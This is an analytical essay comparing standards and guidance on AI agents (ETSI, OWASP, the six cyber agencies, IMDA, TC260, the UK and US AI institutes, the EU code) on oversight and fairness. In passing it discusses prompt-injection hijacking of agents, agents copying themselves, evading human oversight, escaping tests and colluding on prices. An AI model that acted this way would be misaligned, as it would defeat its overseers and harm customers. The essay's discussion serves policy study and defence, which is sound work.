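Two of the three agencies that wrote the October guidance on control incidents are security agencies, yet the definition they helped write includes human oversight. One document isn't enough to judge whether security bodies generally neglect oversight and values. A comparison of several texts on AI agents suggests that security bodies mostly address oversight but largely neglect fairness. It also suggests that a body outside the security field can name unfair treatment as a risk and still give little advice on preventing it.

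### Four texts and ten points

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the European standard EN 304 223. Its 72 provisions were written for AI systems in general, so they also cover agents.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications gives people who build agents a list of security risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The current edition is for 2026, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* breaks OWASP's advice into 41 controls.

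The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber agencies, including CISA and the NSA, in five countries. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that want to deploy agents. IMDA is not strictly a dedicated AI body, because it also regulates telecommunications and media. But it has published AI governance frameworks since at least 2020, and it does not start from the threat of attackers.

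In the table, "required" means a text uses "shall", "recommended" means it advises organisations to act, and "mentioned" means it only raises the subject. ETSI's standard is voluntary, even where it uses "shall".

The codes are the author's own reading of the texts. A dash means the point is not coded, though the text may still cover it. The OWASP column is the least certain because it relies on summaries of OWASP's advice and the names of its ten risks.

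| Point | ETSI | OWASP | Six cyber agencies | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Required (5.1.2-6) | Recommended ("least agency") | Recommended (introduction) | Recommended (2.1.2) |
| Agent's own identity | Mentioned (5.2.1-2) | Recommended (ASI03) | — | Recommended (2.1.2) |
| Hostile input | Required (5.1.2-2) | Recommended (ASI01) | Mentioned ("Increased attack surface") | Recommended (2.3.1) |
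| Logging | Required (5.4.2-1) | Recommended (ASI10) | Recommended, as "ongoing visibility" (introduction) | Recommended (2.3.1) |
| Human approval | Recommended, as oversight in general (5.1.4-1) | Recommended (ASI01) | — | Recommended (2.2.2) |
| Ability to stop the agent | Absent | Recommended (ASI10) | — | Recommended (2.1.2) |
| Overseer's competence and workload | Recommended in part (5.1.4-2) | Mentioned (ASI09) | — | Recommended (2.2.2) |
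| Effects on third parties | Recommended, after security incidents (5.3.1-3) | — | — | Mentioned (1.2.2, 1.2.3) |
| Fairness and rights | Notice about data use required (5.3.1-1); fairness absent | Not in the name of any risk | Privacy mentioned (introduction) | Mentioned (1.2.2) |
| Whether to use an agent at all | Assessment required (5.1.2-1) | Mentioned ("least agency") | Recommended (introduction) | Recommended (2.1.1) |

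Some of these codes are debatable. ETSI requires a tested plan for managing incidents, which another reader might count as a means of stopping an agent. The table marks the point absent because none of the 72 provisions mentions stopping, pausing or disabling a system. ETSI also requires organisations to authenticate their AI assets, but this does not give an agent its own identity when it acts for somebody.

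No published comparison appears to cover these same texts, so there is little to check the codes against. LatticeFlow labels the OWASP list as covering "Accountability & Governance" and "Safety & Reputational Harm", and gives it no label for fairness. The labels agree with the table, but they are weak evidence because they come from a vendor.

### How ETSI words oversight

Whether ETSI neglects oversight depends partly on whether its provisions are requirements or recommendations. If every provision containing a "shall" counts as a requirement, about two thirds of them do (49 of 72), but only one of the five under the principle on human responsibility does. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that designers include the means for human oversight and make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for.

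ETSI's wording is soft on other subjects too. Only one of the four provisions on monitoring a system's behaviour and two of the six on testing are requirements, compared with all six on the supply chain and five of the six on infrastructure. ETSI seems to be firmer about things an organisation can configure or document than about things that need judgement. The soft wording on oversight may therefore reflect how hard oversight is to test more than a lack of interest.

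The one requirement on oversight applies only where human oversight is a risk control. Developers or operators must then design, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. If the online shop relies on its reviewer to catch refunds above $200, for example, it would need a working approval screen and evidence that the payment system waits for the reviewer's decision. If the shop never names the reviewer as a control, the requirement does not apply.

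No provision of the standard covers the overseer's workload. A reviewer with ten seconds per case would be as acceptable as one with 96 seconds, provided the screen worked.

Some of ETSI's provisions cover more than attacks. Systems must also withstand unexpected inputs and their own failures, and operators should analyse their logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs. The shop decides which outputs it desires. If it included paying every valid claim, this analysis could reveal the 100 wrongful refusals a month.

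OWASP's ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers how attackers can exploit an overseer's trust in an agent. For example, a fraudster might get the household agent to present a fake invoice in a reassuring summary, so that the owner approves it. IMDA addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. After 200 correct grocery orders, the owner may approve the next one without reading it, even if no fraudster is involved.

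An approval screen that shows the amount and the recipient in large type could help in both cases. The difference matters more once the agent is in use, because an organisation that worries only about fraud has little reason to examine approvals in a month without an attack, even though its reviewers may have stopped reading the requests.

### Who counts as affected

ETSI's standard has a category for people other than users, "affected entities", but defines it as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A job applicant whom a screening agent rejects is directly affected and doesn't use the agent. Read literally, the standard therefore treats the applicant as neither an end-user nor an affected entity.

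This is probably a drafting slip, since the definition adds that these people do not necessarily interact with the system. Correcting it wouldn't help the applicant much. ETSI recommends that developers and operators support affected entities during and after a cyber security incident, and a wrongful rejection is not such an incident.

The standard protects people's data better. Operators must tell end-users clearly what happens to their data, including where it is stored and who can see it. They must also explain the system's limitations and give notice before they update a model. These requirements serve users' interests, even though a security committee wrote the document. But the provisions do not mention fairness or discrimination, and the document's nearest reference to values is its definition of guardrails, which mentions "ethical or operational guidelines".

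Even a broader list of subjects might change little, because ETSI lets operators choose controls in light of cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked every refusal would cost the shop about $800 a month and return $6,400 to wrongly refused customers. The shop would be $7,200 worse off, counting only its own money, and would have prevented no attack, so it could decline the control and still follow the standard.

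### Advice against using an agent

The six cyber agencies give the most restrictive advice in the four texts. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including eliminating low-value processes. For example, an organisation can stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads, which is safer than having an agent write it.

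This advice could protect people it does not mention. An employer who regarded hiring as sensitive would not let an agent reject applicants, so could not discriminate against them through an agent. But the agencies also recommend aligning the risks of agents with the organisation's existing security model. An employer might therefore conclude that screening applicants is low-risk because a bad decision would not harm the company.

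OWASP's version of this caution is "least agency", which Aikido summarises as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This limits how much an agent may do, but only indirectly addresses whether the organisation should have one. ETSI requires an assessment of the business need and security risks before anyone builds an AI system, but leaves the decision to the organisation.

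IMDA accepts some uses that the six agencies' text, read literally, would rule out. One of its case studies describes agents at Bank of Singapore that read customers' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on the source of their wealth. These data are clearly sensitive, but the bank limits the agents to extracting, drafting and checking, starts them only from predefined workflows, and has people validate the result.

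In another case study, a finance agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 helps run the monthly payroll. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, hidden from the agent. The hardware also blocks any action beyond the limits that the human resources director has set for the month, including a ceiling on the total transfer. Running payroll is not a low-risk task, but these controls would stop many errors and attacks.

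Dayos, a company that automates business software, takes a more selective approach to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The answers put requests into three tiers:

- Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, are fully automated, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
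- For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes and the release of new software.

Dayos therefore decides about each kind of task rather than about agents as a whole. The refund shop could do the same by letting its agent pay small, undisputed claims but not refuse any claim.

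The texts offer little evidence for choosing between these positions. In the case studies, companies describe their own controls and do not compare harm with and without an agent. Part of the disagreement comes from the texts' different intended readers. The cyber agencies want to protect critical systems, while IMDA wants organisations to "adopt agentic AI with greater confidence".

### Singapore's two agencies

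Singapore comes closest to a natural experiment. In October 2025, its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) opened a public consultation on an addendum about securing agents. Three months later, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework at Davos. The two agencies work under the same ministry and address the same generation of agents, so their texts should differ if the type of agency affects the content.

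Security bodies' texts do differ from those of dedicated AI bodies, partly by design. CSA's addendum supplements its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, which exclude AI safety and matters such as fairness, transparency and inclusion from their scope. CSA acknowledges in the guidelines that some of its advice may overlap with these subjects, so it evidently knew about them and left them to others.

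The addendum is not in the coding table, but IMDA's references to it show how the agencies divide the work. IMDA, which still cited the addendum as a draft in May 2026, refers readers to it for how to carry out threat modelling and taint tracing, and for a fuller list of technical controls.

Taint tracing follows untrusted data through a system. For the refund agent, an analyst would mark the customer's message as tainted, then trace it into the model, from there into a command, and finally into the payment system. At each step, the analyst would look for a way that hidden text could trigger a harmful action. A natural control would be to take the refund amount from the order record, which the customer cannot edit.

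This method is well suited to the five successful attacks a month, but it would miss the 100 wrongful refusals, as would other kinds of threat modelling.

IMDA treats cybersecurity as one part of a broader division of duties. In its example, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, and users must use them responsibly. Cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails, test the defences and model threats. IMDA also prefers technical limits much like those a security specialist would choose. It recommends making a tool unavailable to an agent rather than instructing the agent not to use it.

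IMDA mainly adds advice about the people who approve an agent's actions. It recommends checking that they have the expertise to judge those actions, training them to recognise common failures, and keeping approval requests short and clear. It also suggests auditing this oversight by measuring how long approvers take to respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes.

If the refund shop's reviewer checks all 1,000 refusals a month and overturns 80 of the 100 wrongful ones, the override rate is 8%. A fall to 1% could mean the reviewer has started to approve by default. But if a new model makes only ten mistakes in 910 refusals, even a perfect reviewer would override only 1.1%. To tell which has happened, the shop would need to test the reviewer with refusals it knows are wrong. IMDA therefore treats a low rate as a possible warning sign, not as proof of a problem.

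IMDA's examples of when to require approval include editing sensitive data, making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications. Refusing an $80 refund does not clearly belong on this list, unless the shop counts every email to a customer as an irreversible communication or expects the refusal to create legal liability. The list shares the threat model's weakness of focusing more on money leaving the shop than on money the shop wrongly keeps.

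IMDA also suggests denying an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. This is sensible if the household agent is about to pay a stranger, but at the refund shop, honest customers would wait longer for their money whenever the reviewer is ill.

IMDA covers fairness, which CSA's guidelines exclude. "Biased or unfair actions" is one of its five types of risk, with examples from hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers. It also warns that pricing agents at different companies could observe one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. A company modelling threats to its own systems would have no reason to look for this harm, because the company gains from the higher prices its customers pay.

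However, the framework includes few specific measures against these harms where one might expect them. IMDA lists ten factors for assessing a proposed use, including the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible, but none concerns which groups of people would be harmed by its mistakes. Its four suggestions for testing new risks cover accuracy, policy compliance, tool use and robustness to errors. IMDA does state that existing principles such as fairness still apply, and it builds on its 2020 framework, so it may have seen less need to repeat them.

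Accuracy tests could reveal unfairness only if they were designed to. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 typical requests, 100 of them from people writing in a second language. At the error rates from the earlier example, the agent would wrongly refuse, on average, three of these 100 requests and two of the other 400. The shop might not notice a pattern in five mistakes. Even if it did, the pattern could be due to chance, because with equal error rates at least three of five mistakes would fall in the smaller group about 6% of the time. The shop would need to run a larger test and record the language group for each request.

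In IMDA's case study on recruitment, X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, uses oversight to deal with this kind of problem. It leaves shortlisting and final selection to people, and it trains recruiters to recognise that the agents may misread unusual career paths and be less confident about candidates with little recorded history. This helps an applicant who spent ten years raising children, if the recruiter has time to look at her file. The case study does not mention any comparison of error rates between groups, which would show whether the training works.

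Singapore's two agencies cooperate, so their texts don't offer a clean comparison. IMDA adapted its account of an agent's components and sources of risk partly from CSA's draft. In May 2026, IMDA also published advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, drawing on the experience of CSA and several companies. The advice was to avoid using OpenClaw unmodified for financial transactions and to split work between agents with narrow permissions.

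CSA can leave out fairness when another agency, IMDA, covers it, so the omission is weak evidence that security specialists overlook the subject. But this arrangement depends on organisations using both documents. A company that uses CSA's addendum but not IMDA's framework will have good advice on hidden instructions and much less on unfair decisions. In a country with no equivalent of IMDA, there might be no second document to use.

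### China's cybersecurity committee

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, views its subject much more broadly than CSA or ETSI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included social discrimination and a future loss of control over AI among the risks. The committee adopted version 2.0, which covers AI applications in all sectors, on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*.

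The new version gave more prominence to loss of control. China Daily (2025) described preventing it as part of a new governance principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang says the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, which is more than any of the four texts in the table claims.

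The committee also changed how the framework turns risks into advice. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, the European standards bodies' expert office in China, describes specific technical recommendations for each stage of developing and using AI. The framework therefore goes beyond stating principles, although it remains guidance rather than law.

TC260's example refutes the claim that a cybersecurity committee cannot deal with human control or effects on society. TC260 took on these subjects even though China has a separate standards subcommittee for AI, the counterpart of SC 42. The example is weaker evidence about security committees with narrower mandates. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 also has reason to think about social effects because it is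 closely linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content as well as cybersecurity and which published Wang's commentary.

TC260's social concerns also differ from the value requirements that critics usually find missing. Sheehan and Singer note the Chinese Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, alongside growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A rule that stopped the household agent from finding banned news articles for its owner might serve the government's idea of social stability, but it would restrict the owner's autonomy. In a coding table that gave credit for any mention of society, this rule would score the same as a rule against discrimination.

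The Chinese word *anquan* may have made the broad scope easier to adopt. It means both safety and security, so a Chinese committee on *anquan* can take up accidents, attacks and loss of control without appearing to leave its field. Translators have to choose between the two meanings. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) calls the first version a "Security Governance Framework" and then describes the "AI safety risks" it classifies. TC260's own English title for the framework uses "safety", though the committee's English name uses "cybersecurity".

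The word alone probably explains little of TC260's broader scope. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and it appears in the name of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Yet the office's 2023 guide to AI security, one of the sources that ETSI cites for its principle on human responsibility, is about attacks: inputs designed to fool a model, the extraction of private data, and poisoned training data. The German office could have read its word as broadly as TC260 did but kept to security, which suggests that TC260's mandate mattered more than its vocabulary.

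## Is it the home that matters, or the members, the mandate and the money?

China's cybersecurity committee, TC260, seems to have taken on human control and effects on society because its mandate is broad. Mandates, members and money might also explain most of the other differences between bodies. On this view, a standards body writes what its sponsors ask for and its members can agree on, and it matters little whether it is called a security body or an AI body. A security committee that was asked to protect job applicants, and had seats for unions and the money to fill them, would write much the same text as an AI committee.

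The two explanations overlap, since a body's home includes its mandate and members. They differ on whether the body's field, usual methods, and rules for drafting and voting also matter when mandate and members are the same.

### Research on who gets their way

In the 1990s, the IETF gained many new members but kept the same home. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used email addresses to estimate that the share of participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. To find out whether their commercial interests slowed the work, Simcoe traced 2,601 drafts from 1993 to 2003.

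Commercially important subjects may also be technically harder, so simply comparing fast and slow working groups would be misleading. Simcoe instead compared standards with RFCs that only offer information or describe experiments. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but a standard can force some companies to redesign their products, which gives them much more reason to fight over it.

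For each working group, Simcoe calculated the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that were commercial, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the development of a standard, beyond any change for the other documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points during the decade, which implies a delay of 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or nearly eight months. When Simcoe compared only drafts from the same working group, the estimate was smaller but still 5.4 days per point.

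Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. Unlike a company with ten standards under way, a researcher with a single draft cannot give in on one standard in return for support on another.

This is good evidence that members and their interests matter when the home stays the same. But Simcoe measured speed, not content, and the IETF may have changed since 2003.

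Companies can also choose where to take a proposal. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) presents a mathematical model in which the sponsor of an idea needs a certifier's approval to persuade users to adopt it. In the model, a certifier more sympathetic to the sponsor asks for fewer concessions, but its approval is less convincing.

Suppose shops are 40% confident that a new refund agent works well. A lenient body's approval would raise their confidence to 55%, and a strict body's to 75%. If the agent would save them a lot of money, shops might buy it at 50% confidence, so its maker can go to the lenient body. If the savings are modest and shops want to be 70% confident, the maker needs the strict body and must accept its demands. In both cases, the maker has to satisfy the shops, because they choose the agent. Competition between certifiers therefore gives little protection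 to the customers who might be refused a refund, since they have no part in that choice.

In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the model against the rules of real organisations. As predicted, organisations more oriented towards sponsors required fewer concessions from them. The pattern was weaker where sponsors had few organisations to choose from.

Forum shopping partly supports the rival explanation, because a body's output may reflect which sponsors came to it. But sponsors would have no reason to shop around if every body produced the same text. For example, ETSI met the banks' request to inspect encrypted traffic after the IETF turned it down.

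In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) studied who prevails in ISO, IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews, according to their own summary of the book, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). American interests tended to prevail in accounting and European interests in product standards. Economic power doesn't explain this split, since it should have favoured the United States in all three bodies.

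Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that these bodies' procedures reward people who learn about a project early and present a shared position. European standards organisations do both well for products, as do American institutions for finance. Influence therefore depends on how well participants are organised for a particular body's rules, as well as on money. But the study compares business interests from different countries and does not test whether a security committee treats fairness differently from an AI committee.

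### Who takes part

JTC 21, the European AI committee, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other online sources to identify 143 people who appeared to take part (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). The method misses members who do not mention the committee online.

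In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said more than 200 experts were registered. It agreed that most participants came from industry, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out its own questionnaire. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

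Both claims of a majority could be correct. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, company employees would make up 54 of the 143 people, or 38%, and everybody else 62%. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants as industry because they do not have to disclose their clients. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members answered it, so these figures cannot settle the dispute.

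Head counts are a rough guide to influence. National delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, and Corporate Europe Observatory found few civil society members on the national committees that publish their membership lists. Civil society members made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. An official on another national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

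A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same manager. Joining several national bodies in this way would give a company the early information and single voice that Büthe and Mattli consider decisive.

Industry does not hold all the important posts, however. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

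The evidence on SC 42, the international committee, is thinner but suggests a larger role for industry. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its report, a vice president in Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, has more than 4,500 experts from 47 national bodies across all its work, but this total does not show who employs them.

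An anonymous expert active in SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the subcommittee's texts often remained recommendations because technology companies lobbied against requirements, which "cost industry a lot of money". This single account is weak evidence, but it fits Simcoe's finding that commercial members delay standards more than they delay documents with less at stake.

None of these counts covers SC 27 or ETSI's committee on securing AI. This is a serious gap in the rival explanation, because membership can explain why security bodies write different requirements only if those bodies have different members, and the available counts do not show whether they do.

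### What a seat costs

The main burden of taking part is time. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that gathering feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Experts also usually pay for their own travel, and national bodies charge membership fees. To give an idea of the scale with invented figures, a rights group that spent €60,000 on an employee, €6,000 on four trips and €2,000 on fees would need €68,000 a year to follow one committee.

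The EU pays part of the cost for four organisations. According to the Commission, the average yearly support for all their work on standards, including AI, is:

| Organisation | Represents | EU support per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Following JTC 21 at a cost of €68,000 would use almost a fifth of ETUC's grant. No place among the four is reserved for a group that works on discrimination. Some of these groups take part anyway, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and they can apply for other EU funding.

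The four organisations cannot vote, and they have no automatic right to join the work at ISO and IEC. A former representative of European consumers told Corporate Europe Observatory that also working there would double the resources needed. Groups that try to take part through their own country may get little help. In the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that responded had no contact person for small firms, civil society or academics.

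Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of the process. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The decision concerned the Commission's conduct and did not settle whether industry has too much influence.

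### The UK institute drops bias

Two governments have renamed their AI institutes without moving them to another department, which makes it possible to compare their work before and after.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the stated aim to "explore all the risks", starting with social harms, according to eWeek. Meyer (2025) described its main concerns as weapons and the loss of human control over AI, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

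The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (UK government, 2025). Others would deal with bias. The government also told Parliament that these had always been the team's priorities, and Meyer reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security from the start.

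The institute's early publications partly support Hogarth. In February 2024 it listed societal impacts, including bias, among its areas of testing, but the results it published that May on five language models covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, agents and safeguards.

Critics worried about what the change signalled as well as its effect on the government institute's work. In the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit removal of bias from the government institute's scope. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, saw a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, and warned that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own. The government gave an assurance that others would deal with bias, but that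 did not give them the government institute's staff or its access to unreleased models.

After "security" entered its name, the institute dropped bias from its work but continued to study loss of control and effects on people's opinions. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves without human help. In July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers also worked on a study of political persuasion by chatbots, led by Kobi Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 participants.

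### The US institute changes its name twice

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie. But CIO Dive noted concerns that proposed budget cuts and staff departures would reduce NIST's capacity. This is the simplest form of the money explanation, since an institute without enough staff cannot do all the work in its mandate, whatever its name.

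By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA hurrying to change its communications and digital systems after a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence". The order applied well beyond the bodies that write AI standards.

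NIST's list of the centre's publications, together with its stated tasks, gives a fair picture of what changed in the UK and the US:

| Change | Dropped | Survived | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Bias | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | A criminal misuse team |
| US, June 2025 | "Safety" from the name | Model testing, agreements with developers, work on agent security | Assessments of Chinese models, opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
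| US, autumn 2026 | No task of any substance | Nearly the same task list | "SI" in place of "AI" |

The US AI Safety Institute began working on agents before it was first renamed. In January 2025, it published research on how attackers can hijack agents with planted instructions. Under its new name, CAISI, it expanded this work into an inquiry and a standards initiative, so the renaming alone does not explain its focus on agent security.

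The clearest additions in 2025 were about foreign competition. The centre has since assessed several Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. Its tasks, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include looking for foreign influence in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. None of the listed tasks mentions fairness or rights.

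The October guidance on control incidents shows that a mandate does not fully determine what a body writes. The guidance covers people's ability to oversee and stop an agent, which the task list does not mention, although it does mention security, weapons and backdoors. CAISSI's staff could justify this as guidance on security, but they could also have written a narrower document. Its November draft was closer to the listed tasks, since it covered how to measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

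### Telling the mandate from the home

A proper test would give the same request to two bodies from different fields, with the same budget and a similar mix of members, and compare their drafts. The renaming of the institutes is far from such a test, because in both countries a new government had recently taken office and the name and priorities changed at about the same time.

Events in the US offer some evidence that a name has little effect by itself. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners new instructions that omitted earlier references to AI safety and fairness and called for less "ideological bias". The institute kept its old name for another three months, so at least some of its priorities changed before its name did. The 2026 renaming left its tasks almost unchanged.

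However, a body's name is only a small part of its institutional home, and a planned move may better test whether the home matters. Reuters, citing a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director. If the three keep the same tasks, later guidance might show whether the move made a difference. But the science adviser and the cyber director had reportedly been helping to manage the centre for six months already, so the move would not be a complete change of home.

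Another approach, based on Simcoe's method, is to use a comparison group. Japan and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their AI institutes in 2025. If the UK institute published less on bias after the change while the Japanese and Canadian institutes did not, that would be stronger evidence than the UK's record alone. It still could not separate the effect of the name from that of the mandate, because the UK government changed both in the same announcement.

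Comparing SC 42 with JTC 21 is a better test of whether the mandate matters. Both are dedicated AI committees, and they share many corporate experts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Microsoft employee who edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. Yet JTC 21 wrote its own standard to fit the AI Act's focus on risks to people.

An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged its definition of risk until the question came up under the European law. The change was difficult, and the dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the European work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed such delays. Civil society is better represented in JTC 21 than in SC 42, so the membership may explain part of the difference. But the legal request gave those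 members an argument they would not have had in SC 42.

A body's mandate therefore seems to have the largest effect on which subjects it covers, while its members and money matter more for how strict the text is and how long it takes. A mandate to protect people is not enough without them, as W3C found when advertisers would not give up income for Do Not Track.

The home still has some influence of its own, because its rules determine who votes and when outsiders first see a draft. It also affects how easily a mandate can change. A minister removed bias from the UK institute's scope with an announcement, but removing fundamental rights from the AI Act, the law behind JTC 21's standards, would require an amendment agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

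## Would a new body for AI agents do better?

If mandates largely determine what bodies cover, a government could create a new body with a mandate to address every harm that AI agents cause, including those that existing texts omit. Several schemes already operating outside the standards committees give some idea of how it might perform, as do two proposals from the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. These schemes and proposals differ in who writes the criteria and who checks them.

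| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | If a company fails | Oversight and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, with details left to each developer | The EU's AI Office | Corrective measures or a fine | Both, for large-scale risks |
| Illinois audit law | Each developer | An auditor the developer hires | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Oversight in part; not fairness |
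| Anthropic's leaked bill | No public body | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court can block the model | Loss of control; not fairness |
| Amodei's outline | Not settled | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government can block the model | Loss of control; not fairness |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A private company and its partners | Auditors the company accredits | No certificate | "Accountability" and "society" are among its six principles |
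| Agentic AI Foundation | Mostly engineers at technology companies | Nobody, beyond tests of compatibility | Software may not connect | A way to ask for approval; not fairness |

### A code with a regulator behind it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. The experts finished in July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting. SC 42's guidance on human oversight took about 34 months to reach a final draft.

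The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to the law firm BCLP, the model features relevant to these risks include the ability to evade human oversight, misalignment with human intent and discriminatory bias. The chapter therefore covers both oversight and values, but a single shop's 100 wrongful refusals a month are far too small a harm to count as a systemic risk.

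One commitment in the code addresses the concern that nobody at a company may be responsible when an agent escapes from a test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that a developer must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A developer might assign these to a board committee, the head of research, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. It must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can compare that description with who does the work. The commitment's last measure, to promote a healthy risk culture, is much harder to check.

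The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office needs staff to use these powers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

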